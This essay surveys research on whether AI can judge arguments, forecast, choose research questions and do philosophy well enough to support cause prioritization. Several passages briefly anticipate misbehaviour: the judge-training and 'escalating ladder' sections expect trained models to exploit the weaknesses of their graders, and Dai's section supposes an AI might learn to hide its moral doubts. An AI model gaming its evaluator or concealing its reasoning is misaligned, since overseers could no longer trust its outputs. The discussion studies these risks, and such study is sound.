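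Claude Opus 5 had the highest score at launch, 73.6 ± 2.1. The estimated ceiling is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100), because even a perfect judge could not match noisy human ratings exactly. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. DTBench is nearly saturated, since Claude Fable 5 answers 98 per cent of its questions correctly, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start saturating in about a year.

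A model's score on the index is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The index's main weakness is that one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in LMCA. For many arguments the average is just one person's rating, so a high score largely means that a model agrees with Cooper.

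Other people tend to agree with her too. On 209 arguments in an earlier version of the dataset, the average gap between her first ratings and Caspar Oesterheld's was 0.139 (0 means identical ratings), compared with 0.208 between hers and those of GPT-5, the best model at the time. The team also had four to six people rate 52 arguments independently and then discuss them for seven or eight hours. Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, but three stayed large. In one case, the raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was while disagreeing about whether its conclusion was correct, which supports the idea behind the dataset. However, the raters were the researchers themselves and two people they work with, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

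The test measures a skill that is useful for macrostrategy but is only part of what it requires. A good judge of arguments should see that the case for putting extinction risk above everything else is much weaker if the risk stays at 10 per cent in every later century. A foundation would still have to weigh that objection against many others, and notice any that nobody had written down. The index doesn't yet measure whether models can come up with good objections, although the team has a method for this and hopes to add it.

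The 2025 paper also has some evidence on whether skill carries over from subjects with clear answers. Models that were better in general were also better at judging arguments, which is encouraging. But switching on their extended "thinking" made little difference. The researchers' best guess was that developers had trained this reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it didn't carry over to philosophy.

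### Training a judge that dislikes slop

Developers who want to train models to reason well about philosophy need something that can score thousands of attempts. A follow-up experiment, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, used Cooper's ratings to train Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, to do this scoring. The model read a position and a critique and gave a whole-number rating from 0 to 9. Training moved its ratings closer to Cooper's and, on critiques it had not seen, closed about half the gap between the untrained model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

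Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques. In one test set, the expert had rated 58 critiques by models and 42 by people at 0.1 or lower, which makes them practically worthless. Before training, Qwen rated 29 per cent of those by models and 10 per cent of those by people at 0.9 or higher. After training, it rated none of them that high.

This matters for slop, the competent-looking but wrong research that Wentworth expects from early advanced AI. If developers had used the untrained judge's scores as rewards, a model could have received a top score for a worthless critique, and training would have encouraged it to write more of them. The experiment suggests that a few hundred expert ratings can remove much of this weakness.

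The researchers caution that the gap between 29 and 10 per cent may partly reflect how they built the dataset, because they deliberately included some model-written critiques that other AI judges had overrated or disagreed about. The trained judge might also have learned to penalize a certain style. The improvement remained when they had the critiques reworded, though a superficial cue could survive rewording. The improvement also held after translation into Mandarin in three of five test sets, and longer training improved the Mandarin results in the one set where they tried it. More importantly, the experiment left out the hardest test, which is to use the judge on a model trained to score well with it. The researchers expect such a model to find ways of exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

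### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a skill closer to cause prioritization, choosing the better of two AI safety projects. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, which were all for experimental work. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs of proposals. Another human researcher would agree with them on an estimated 77 per cent.

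The team arrived at the 92 pairs through discussion and filtering. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 per cent among judgements in which a researcher felt strong confidence, and to 77 per cent when the team also dropped pairs whose scores were less than two points apart. So even for experimental proposals in their own field, experts agree reliably only on clear cases, and only after discussion. Macrostrategists comparing whole research programmes would probably agree less.

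Critics of the study pointed out that the models could not discuss anything and that both sides had little time. One estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used little computation and could not search the web. The team accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. It also found that Fable 5 improved with more computation, though other models did not.

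The test had only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and almost all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. General ability doesn't seem to be enough for this kind of judgement, or at least for agreement with these researchers.

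Models do far better when they can use results to correct their judgement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model decided which experiments to run, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half the computing power, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The computing-power estimate is uncertain, and the model could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient as the expert. By contrast, a model in TASTE has to predict which project will work out, without learning from failed experiments along the way. A foundation choosing between mosquito nets and a virus-detection system is in a situation much closer to TASTE's.

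### Forecasting, where judgement meets an outcome

In October 2025, lecturers at Nigerian universities were holding a two-week warning strike. Two AI forecasters estimated the chance that their union would call another nationwide strike, lasting at least a week, before the end of the year. Their estimates were 72 and 30 per cent, and the union called no such strike.

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. On this question the first forecaster scores 0.72 squared, or 0.52, and the second scores 0.30 squared, or 0.09. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 on every question. An event with a 72 per cent chance fails to happen 28 per cent of the time, so a single question is weak evidence of accuracy, and testers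 average scores over hundreds.

AI now rivals the best human forecasters by this kind of measure. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, where looking up past data helps less.

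The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, however, and the institute uses a statistical method to extend them to new questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving machines with a fixed record of human performance. The company has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also says that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price. By August none of them had clearly beaten that price, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. An entrant could therefore do well on these questions by repeating the market price.

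In a live contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus between January and April 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions by an average of 1.25 points, which could easily be luck. On a yes-or-no question, that lead is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 60.8 per cent instead of 60. In the spring 2025 contest, the professionals led by 20 points, equivalent to 73 per cent instead of 60. Individually, nine of the ten professionals in the 2026 contest beat every bot, but they had three days for each question and could talk to one another. On these results, the best AI systems are as good as the best people, or slightly worse, at forecasting questions that resolve within months.

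### Strategic mistakes in forecasts

The Nigerian strike example comes from a test called Bench to the Future 2. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, saved millions of web pages from around October 2025 and had AI agents use them to forecast 1,417 events whose outcomes had since become known. The best agent built on a single standard model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.131. The team also built a forecaster that combined methods such as averaging several runs and correcting for known biases. It scored 0.119 on a slightly smaller set of questions, where Opus 4.6 scored 0.130.

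Expert human forecasters then read 130 of the Opus agent's forecasts, chosen because they were among its least accurate or trailed the team's own forecaster by the most. They thought most were good forecasts of surprising events, but found serious strategic errors in 24. Some of these errors were in forecasting technique, such as relying on past frequencies after circumstances had changed. In other cases, the agent misjudged what political or business leaders wanted, or whether they would do what they said.

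In the Nigerian case, Opus took the union president at his word when he said there would be "no going back" in the next phase. It had also read his statement that the union would meet again before deciding, but left this out of its final reasoning. The team's forecaster treated the threat as a bargaining move and noticed that talks were going well.

The other detailed case is a Brazilian environmental bill that had stalled all year. Opus ran 17 searches on bill numbers and parliamentary procedure and gave the bill a 30 per cent chance. It did not look for reasons the government might suddenly want the bill passed. Brazil was about to host COP30, the UN climate summit, and the lower house approved the bill 12 days before the summit opened. The team's forecaster had identified the summit as a strong political motive and gave the bill a 70 per cent chance. In a second run, Opus found information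 about the summit but still gave only 35 per cent.

The team's forecaster also gave more attention to how it might be wrong, which was one of the three most prominent features in 38 per cent of its explanations, against 10 per cent of Opus's. This comparison is weaker evidence than the case studies, because a single model did the ranking and the team's forecaster wrote its explanations to a fixed structure. The test also leaned towards politics and economics, which may be why so many of the errors concerned leaders' motives. The experts didn't look for forecasts that were right for the wrong reasons.

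A macrostrategist could easily make these mistakes. Predicting whether two governments would keep to an agreement to slow AI development requires judging what their leaders want and how far to believe them. The missing summit came to light only after the outcome was known, so readers of a report on the next fifty years might never find out if it left out something equally important.

### From forecasting to macrostrategy

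Some people would trust the methods that do best on checkable questions to answer uncheckable ones too. Forecasting is a natural place to find such methods, and a system that understands political motives well enough to forecast three months ahead probably understands something useful about them over ten years. But much of what helps over three months doesn't help over fifty years, because there will be no recent news about the event, no market price, and often no record of how frequently similar things have happened.

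Some differences between forecasts that matter enormously to a foundation also barely affect the Brier score. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic in the next decade at 1 per cent, and another puts it at 10 per cent. If no such pandemic occurs, they score 0.0001 and 0.01. Liptay's team measured a slightly larger gap between Opus 4.6 and its own forecaster, but it did so over 1,367 questions, whereas the pandemic forecast is a single question that takes ten years to resolve. Yet the second forecast makes a system for detecting new viruses look ten times as valuable as the first does. Testers could check forecasters on many other unlikely events that resolve sooner, and a good record on those should be some evidence of skill on the pandemic question. It would be weaker evidence if those events, like large earthquakes, had long historical records.

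Liptay and colleagues suggest adding conditional questions about what will happen if somebody takes a particular step. These would be more useful for strategy, because a foundation wants to know what its money would change. They are also harder to score, because if nobody takes the step, nobody learns what would have happened.

Other questions have no outcome to check an answer against. A good forecaster might estimate how many deaths a million dollars' worth of mosquito nets would prevent and how much the virus-detection system would reduce the chance of a disaster, but no future event will show how many preventable deaths the foundation should accept in exchange for a slightly safer century. LMCA includes ethical arguments of this kind, but scoring them again depends on expert opinion.

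Finally, research also involves choosing the question, which these forecasting tests did not require. The forecasters received precise questions with deadlines and detailed rules for deciding the answer. The Opus agent, for example, did not have to work out that a Brazilian bill was worth its attention. Models seem weaker at choosing questions. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research in political economy with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

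*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test with a similar result. It had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available by 2025, and compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but did much worse on concrete approaches. This comparison rewards predicting what researchers will do rather than knowing what they should do. A model would score worse for proposing an important problem that everyone else had overlooked, even though finding such problems is a large part of the purpose of cause prioritization.

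## Trials in philosophy and cause prioritization

A foundation that decides how many preventable deaths to accept in exchange for a slightly safer century is doing moral philosophy. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and cryptocurrency, doubts that people understand philosophy well enough to hand such questions to AI. He thinks they have neglected metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning good.

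### Dai's argument

According to Dai, philosophers work on confusing problems using methods they can apply but can't explain well. Mathematicians can state what counts as a proof much more clearly than anyone can state what counts as a good answer to the question of how much people in the year 3000 matter. Developers therefore can't write good philosophical reasoning into a program, and they can't reliably tell whether a model has learned it in training. As a result, AI may improve much faster at programming and mathematics than at philosophy or strategy. *What is "metaphilosophy" and how does it relate to AI safety?* describes a danger of this lag, which is that an AI could be capable enough to cause a disaster while relying on a mistake about ethics, decision theory or infinity. In June 2026, Dai and Fin Moorhouse discussed on Forethought's podcast whether the lag is inevitable, and whether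 people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with questions about the long-run future.

One remedy would be to program an AI with an explicit method for making philosophical progress, but nobody has such a method. An AI could instead learn the skill, but people would still have to check what it had learned. Dai also worries that models may seem to improve at philosophy more than they really do, which would lead many more people to trust them.

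In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai complains that almost nobody else works on metaphilosophy, and describes four people he knows. One expects the first advanced AI to copy human minds into computers and leave the philosophy to the copies. Another has an idea but no time to write it up. The other two think about the subject occasionally or consider it important, but spend their time on other work.

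A reader who was building a company replied that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. Physicists build particle accelerators to test their ideas, and this reader expected to learn more philosophy from running an institution than from thinking alone. The reader also doubted that there is any correct way to do philosophy, a possibility Dai had considered and wished more people would study. The advice about feedback is good for strategy, since a founder soon learns whether a plan works, but no company's results will show how much future people matter. Another reader pointed out that even if philosophy has no correct method, people still have to decide which kinds of reasoning they endorse before they delegate to machines smarter than they are.

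Dai has since argued that aligning an AI can conflict with making it philosophically competent, meaning able to reason well about questions that have no agreed method of answer. Philosophers still disagree about whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, these truths may sometimes require something other than what people want, so an AI that reasoned well could not be certain that it should always do what people want. Training it to be certain might teach it to deny that moral truths exist, to avoid applying its doubts to its own values, or to hide its doubts. Dai calls this a recent realization and is unsure how much weight to give it.

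One reply is that developers could have one system do philosophical research without acting on it, while others plan or follow instructions for people. This seems workable for a foundation, because an AI that writes moral arguments doesn't need control of the budget. But the foundation would still have to judge the arguments, and Dai's original problem is that people don't know how. In the meantime, Dai would like philosophers to focus on explaining these problems to AI researchers and decision-makers, because solving them directly is so hard.

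### The ladder and Shulman's proposal

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), written as a visiting scholar at Forethought, he gives about a 60 per cent chance that the world could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Even if that isn't possible, he expects AI to get closer to the right answers than people do.

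His main reason is that people already know things they can't verify. They know that the universe is billions of years old and didn't appear five minutes ago with fossils and false memories. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and philosophical ability came along with general intelligence, but developers could aim for that ability directly. Philosophy also needs few physical experiments, so progress could be fast. He recognizes that intelligence may only make a thinker's beliefs more consistent, which doesn't help if the starting points are wrong.

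He offers two detailed plans. In the first, which he calls an escalating ladder, human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they reach conclusions the graders favour. Developers use the grades to train a better generation of systems, which then grades the next, and so on. The plan relies on Leike's claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. For example, most philosophers can tell that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit did excellent work, though few could have done it themselves.

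Moorhouse, interviewing Adelstein for Forethought, was sceptical that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough. Small errors could build up. If each generation passed on 95 per cent of the standards that careful people would endorse, and replaced the rest with habits that merely impress graders, only about 60 per cent of the original standards would remain after ten generations. Cooper and Oesterheld's team expected a model trained against their philosophical judge to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and repeated self-evaluation would create that risk in every generation.

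The choice of initial graders also matters. One of Dai's readers observed that analytic philosophers, who value explicit argument, and phenomenologists, who study the structure of experience, may each deny that the other's answers are philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog grants that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree. He suggests training several lines of graders and trusting them where they agree. Their agreement would be weaker evidence if they had all learned from the same books.

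He considers the second plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, arguably the most promising. Developers would train several very capable AI systems to reason in different ways. For example, one might trust intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple general principles. Testers would see which systems did best on mathematics, science and forecasting, then put the philosophical questions to those systems. Unlike the ladder, this plan selects a method of reasoning using questions whose answers can be checked.

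This approach fails if the methods that do best on checkable questions are wrong for uncheckable ones. A system that favours simple theories might beat its rivals at physics, then prefer an ethical theory that counts only total happiness because it is simple. A rival that gave more weight to the intuition that promises matter would have lost at physics for reasons unrelated to promises. Two systems might also forecast equally well but disagree on moral questions about future people, and the tests wouldn't help to choose between them. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that moral truth may depend on starting intuitions that no checkable test selects for. He hopes that a superintelligent system would at least lack common human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because it is hard to picture.

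Even a correct answer might not persuade anyone. One reader of his post predicted that a superintelligent AI would say there are no objective moral truths, but philosophers like him would refuse to accept it.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Carlsmith says he thinks AI systems need to do philosophy in ways that humans would endorse on reflection. Developers could apply this standard without first settling whether there are moral truths. But nobody can observe what people would endorse after reflecting for much longer than they ever have, so developers would have to estimate it from the imperfect reflection people actually do.

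### What philosophers have found by trying

Philosophers have run a few experiments, most of which measure how AI-written philosophy looks to readers. In an early one, *Results* (2022), Eric Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and Matthew Crosby trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model, on most of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings. They put ten questions to both Dennett and the model and asked people to tell the answers apart. Even experts on Dennett had difficulty. This is evidence that the model imitated Dennett well, but a convincing imitation could still contain an argument he would have rejected.

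A longer study followed 16 philosophers for three years. In interviews they consistently denied that AI was doing real philosophy, and as they became more familiar with it they raised objections about understanding, embodiment and responsibility. But when they rated answers without knowing who had written them, they credited AI with kinds of originality usually associated with human philosophers. Yibo Meng and three colleagues, who ran the study, called this "a failure of expectation calibration". Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, suspects some goalpost-moving. The philosophers may still have been consistent, since an answer can be original even if its author doesn't understand it or take responsibility for it. The blind ratings are more useful to a foundation than the interviews, although 16 people is a small sample and an original argument can be wrong.

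Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing whether answers are correct. They used neuron diagrams, made popular by the philosopher David Lewis, which show events triggering or preventing other events. In a typical puzzle, two people throw stones at a window. The first stone breaks it, but the second would have broken it a moment later. The question is whether the first throw caused the break. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini correctly identified causes in cases that philosophers dispute. But Vervoort and Nikolaev assessed the answers with a definition of cause that they proposed themselves, so a philosopher who rejects that definition could reasonably reject some of the marks.

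The details of a blind test can make it easier to pass than it sounds. Jacob Pfau designed one for a prediction market, *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?* Three judges with philosophical training would each rank one AI-generated idea against three from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. The AI would pass if at least two of the judges didn't rank its idea last. If its ideas were as good as the others, each judge would rank the AI's idea last a quarter of the time, and the AI would pass 84 per cent of the time. If each judge ranked its idea last half the time, it would still have an even chance of passing. Pfau also planned to pick the AI ideas most likely to succeed, so the test would measure the best of a model's output, as selected by a person.

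A larger trial, Goodsell and Thornley's *AI Philosophy Competition*, is under way. It offers $11,000 in prizes for essays written mainly by AI, with a deadline of October 31, 2026. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and results are due at the end of January 2027. Entrants must explain how they produced each essay, so the competition could show which methods help. Because every essay must be mainly AI-written, the ranking won't show how the winner compares with a good human paper.

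### Papers, referees and working accounts

Some AI-written philosophy has already passed peer review. *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* (Goldstein, August 2026) describes how Claude wrote most of a paper that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published. Goldstein supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors, and he compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" working with a PhD student. The case was not an experiment, but it shows that a good journal will accept AI prose when a philosopher directs it. It does not show that AI can choose its own thesis, and Hall and Myers found models weak at choosing questions.

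Many other philosophers seem to be using AI less openly. In *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, Noichl (2026) ran an AI detector over 11,954 papers from 2021 to 2026. The share it flagged rose after 2022 and reached about 12 per cent in 2026. *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (Daily Nous, 2026) notes that the figure depends on the choice of detector and on how many false alarms the user accepts. The figure measures how widely philosophers use AI, not how good the resulting papers are.

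Referees may be using AI too. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* (2026) describes a PhD student who suspected that a journal had sent an AI-written report. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that an expert's decision to write something is itself evidence that it deserves attention, and that publication in a selective journal adds more. If an AI wrote the paper and another AI reviewed it, readers can infer much less from the journal's name than before.

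Philosophers' impressions of AI models vary widely. In December 2024, Rebecca Lowe thought OpenAI's o1 could easily earn a doctorate, an opinion discussed in Daily Nous' *Gpt could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic* (2024). One commenter answered with a transcript of o1 struggling with variations on classic brainteasers. Will MacAskill talked to Robert Wiblin in February 2026 about "how absurdly useful ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy". Bentham's Bulldog puts current models above most undergraduates and somewhat below PhD students. These opinions are informed, but none comes from a controlled comparison. A model can also be very useful to an expert who catches its mistakes and still be unreliable for anyone else.

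Several philosophers are building tools to work around the models' weaknesses. *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* (Daily Nous, 2026) describes a literature review tool that two of them released because general chatbots may cite odd or imaginary sources. Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros have a working prototype of another tool, Pensatura. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) writes that he wants it to supply "philosophy on demand" quickly enough to inform important decisions. For each argument, Pensatura records the premises, the objections, and a separate claim about how the premises support the conclusion. It uses Lean to check arguments written in formal terms. A foundation could use such a record to see which premise it disputes. But like Ought's argument trees, the record includes only the considerations that somebody has put into it.

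In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) expects AI systems to drive much of philosophical research and to make the discipline depend more on capital. Whoever pays for the computing would then have more say over which questions get attention, and choosing those questions is also a cause-prioritization decision.

### Where models say to give

Much of the work on cause prioritization comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited resources. The Unjournal, a non-profit that pays experts to evaluate research in public, has compared its experts' evaluations with those of AI models. This comparison is relevant to the empirical side of cause prioritization, where a foundation has to decide, for example, which studies of mosquito nets to trust. Close agreement would suggest that a model can assess a study roughly as an expert does,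 but it would not show that the study was the right one to base a decision on.

When people ask leading models directly where to give, the models often answer as an effective altruist would, although the answer can change with the wording of the prompt. The models were trained on a great deal of effective altruist writing about giving and may be repeating it, so their answers are not clearly independent support for the movement's views.

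Such agreement may be very weak evidence, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a foundation thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that nets are the best use of its money. A model would recommend nets 90 per cent of the time if they were the best choice and 85 per cent if they weren't, because its training text contains praise for them either way. After a recommendation for nets, the foundation should raise its estimate only to about 51 per cent (90 ÷ 175). Asking three more models trained on the same text would add almost no evidence.

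A better test would describe an unfamiliar charity, vary its costs and trial results, and check whether the model's recommendation changed when it should. Testers could also remove the charity's name, or add an irrelevant detail that makes it sound like a cause effective altruists favour. If a model chose well in 90 per cent of such cases, its advice on costs and effects would deserve serious consideration. The test would still not assess the model's values, because testers would have to assume some values to say which charity was best.

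A model makes an error if it names different charities when two prompts express the same aim in different words. But prompts can also differ in their aims. Someone who asks where to give in memory of a relative who died of cancer may want a different answer from someone who asks how to save the most lives. Testers should therefore state the aim before they count a changed answer as an error.

### A prioritization question in parts

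The choice between $10 million of mosquito nets and a virus-detection system illustrates how much of a cause-prioritization judgement AI could help to check. The numbers here are invented.

| Step | Assumed answer | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths the nets would prevent | 2,000 | Trials, disease statistics and later surveys |
| Chance of a catastrophic pandemic while the system runs | 1% or 10% | Forecasters' records on other rare events |
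| Deaths in such a pandemic | 20 million | A small number of past pandemics |
| Share of those deaths the system would prevent | 1% | Drills and smaller outbreaks |
| Value of preventing a child's death compared with an adult's | Equal | Nothing; this is a moral judgement |
| Options worth comparing | Nets and detection | Nothing, until somebody thinks of another |

If the pandemic happened, the system would prevent 200,000 deaths. At a 1 per cent chance, that is 2,000 expected deaths prevented, the same as the nets. At 10 per cent, it is 20,000, which makes detection ten times better than the nets. AI systems with good forecasting records on rare events could help estimate that chance.

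Suppose the foundation values preventing a child's death twice as much as preventing an adult's, because a child loses more years of life. Most people who die of malaria are young children. If the nets prevent only children's deaths and the detection system prevents only adults', the nets are worth 4,000 adult deaths prevented. That is more than the system is worth at a 1 per cent chance, but less than it is worth at 10 per cent. A model can work out what follows from each way of weighting children's deaths, and can point out if the foundation's other grants imply a different weighting, but it can't settle which weighting the foundation should use.

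The last row may be where a model could help most easily. If it suggested a third option that nobody had considered, such as stockpiling protective masks, the foundation wouldn't have to trust its judgement, because staff could look up the costs and run the same comparison themselves.
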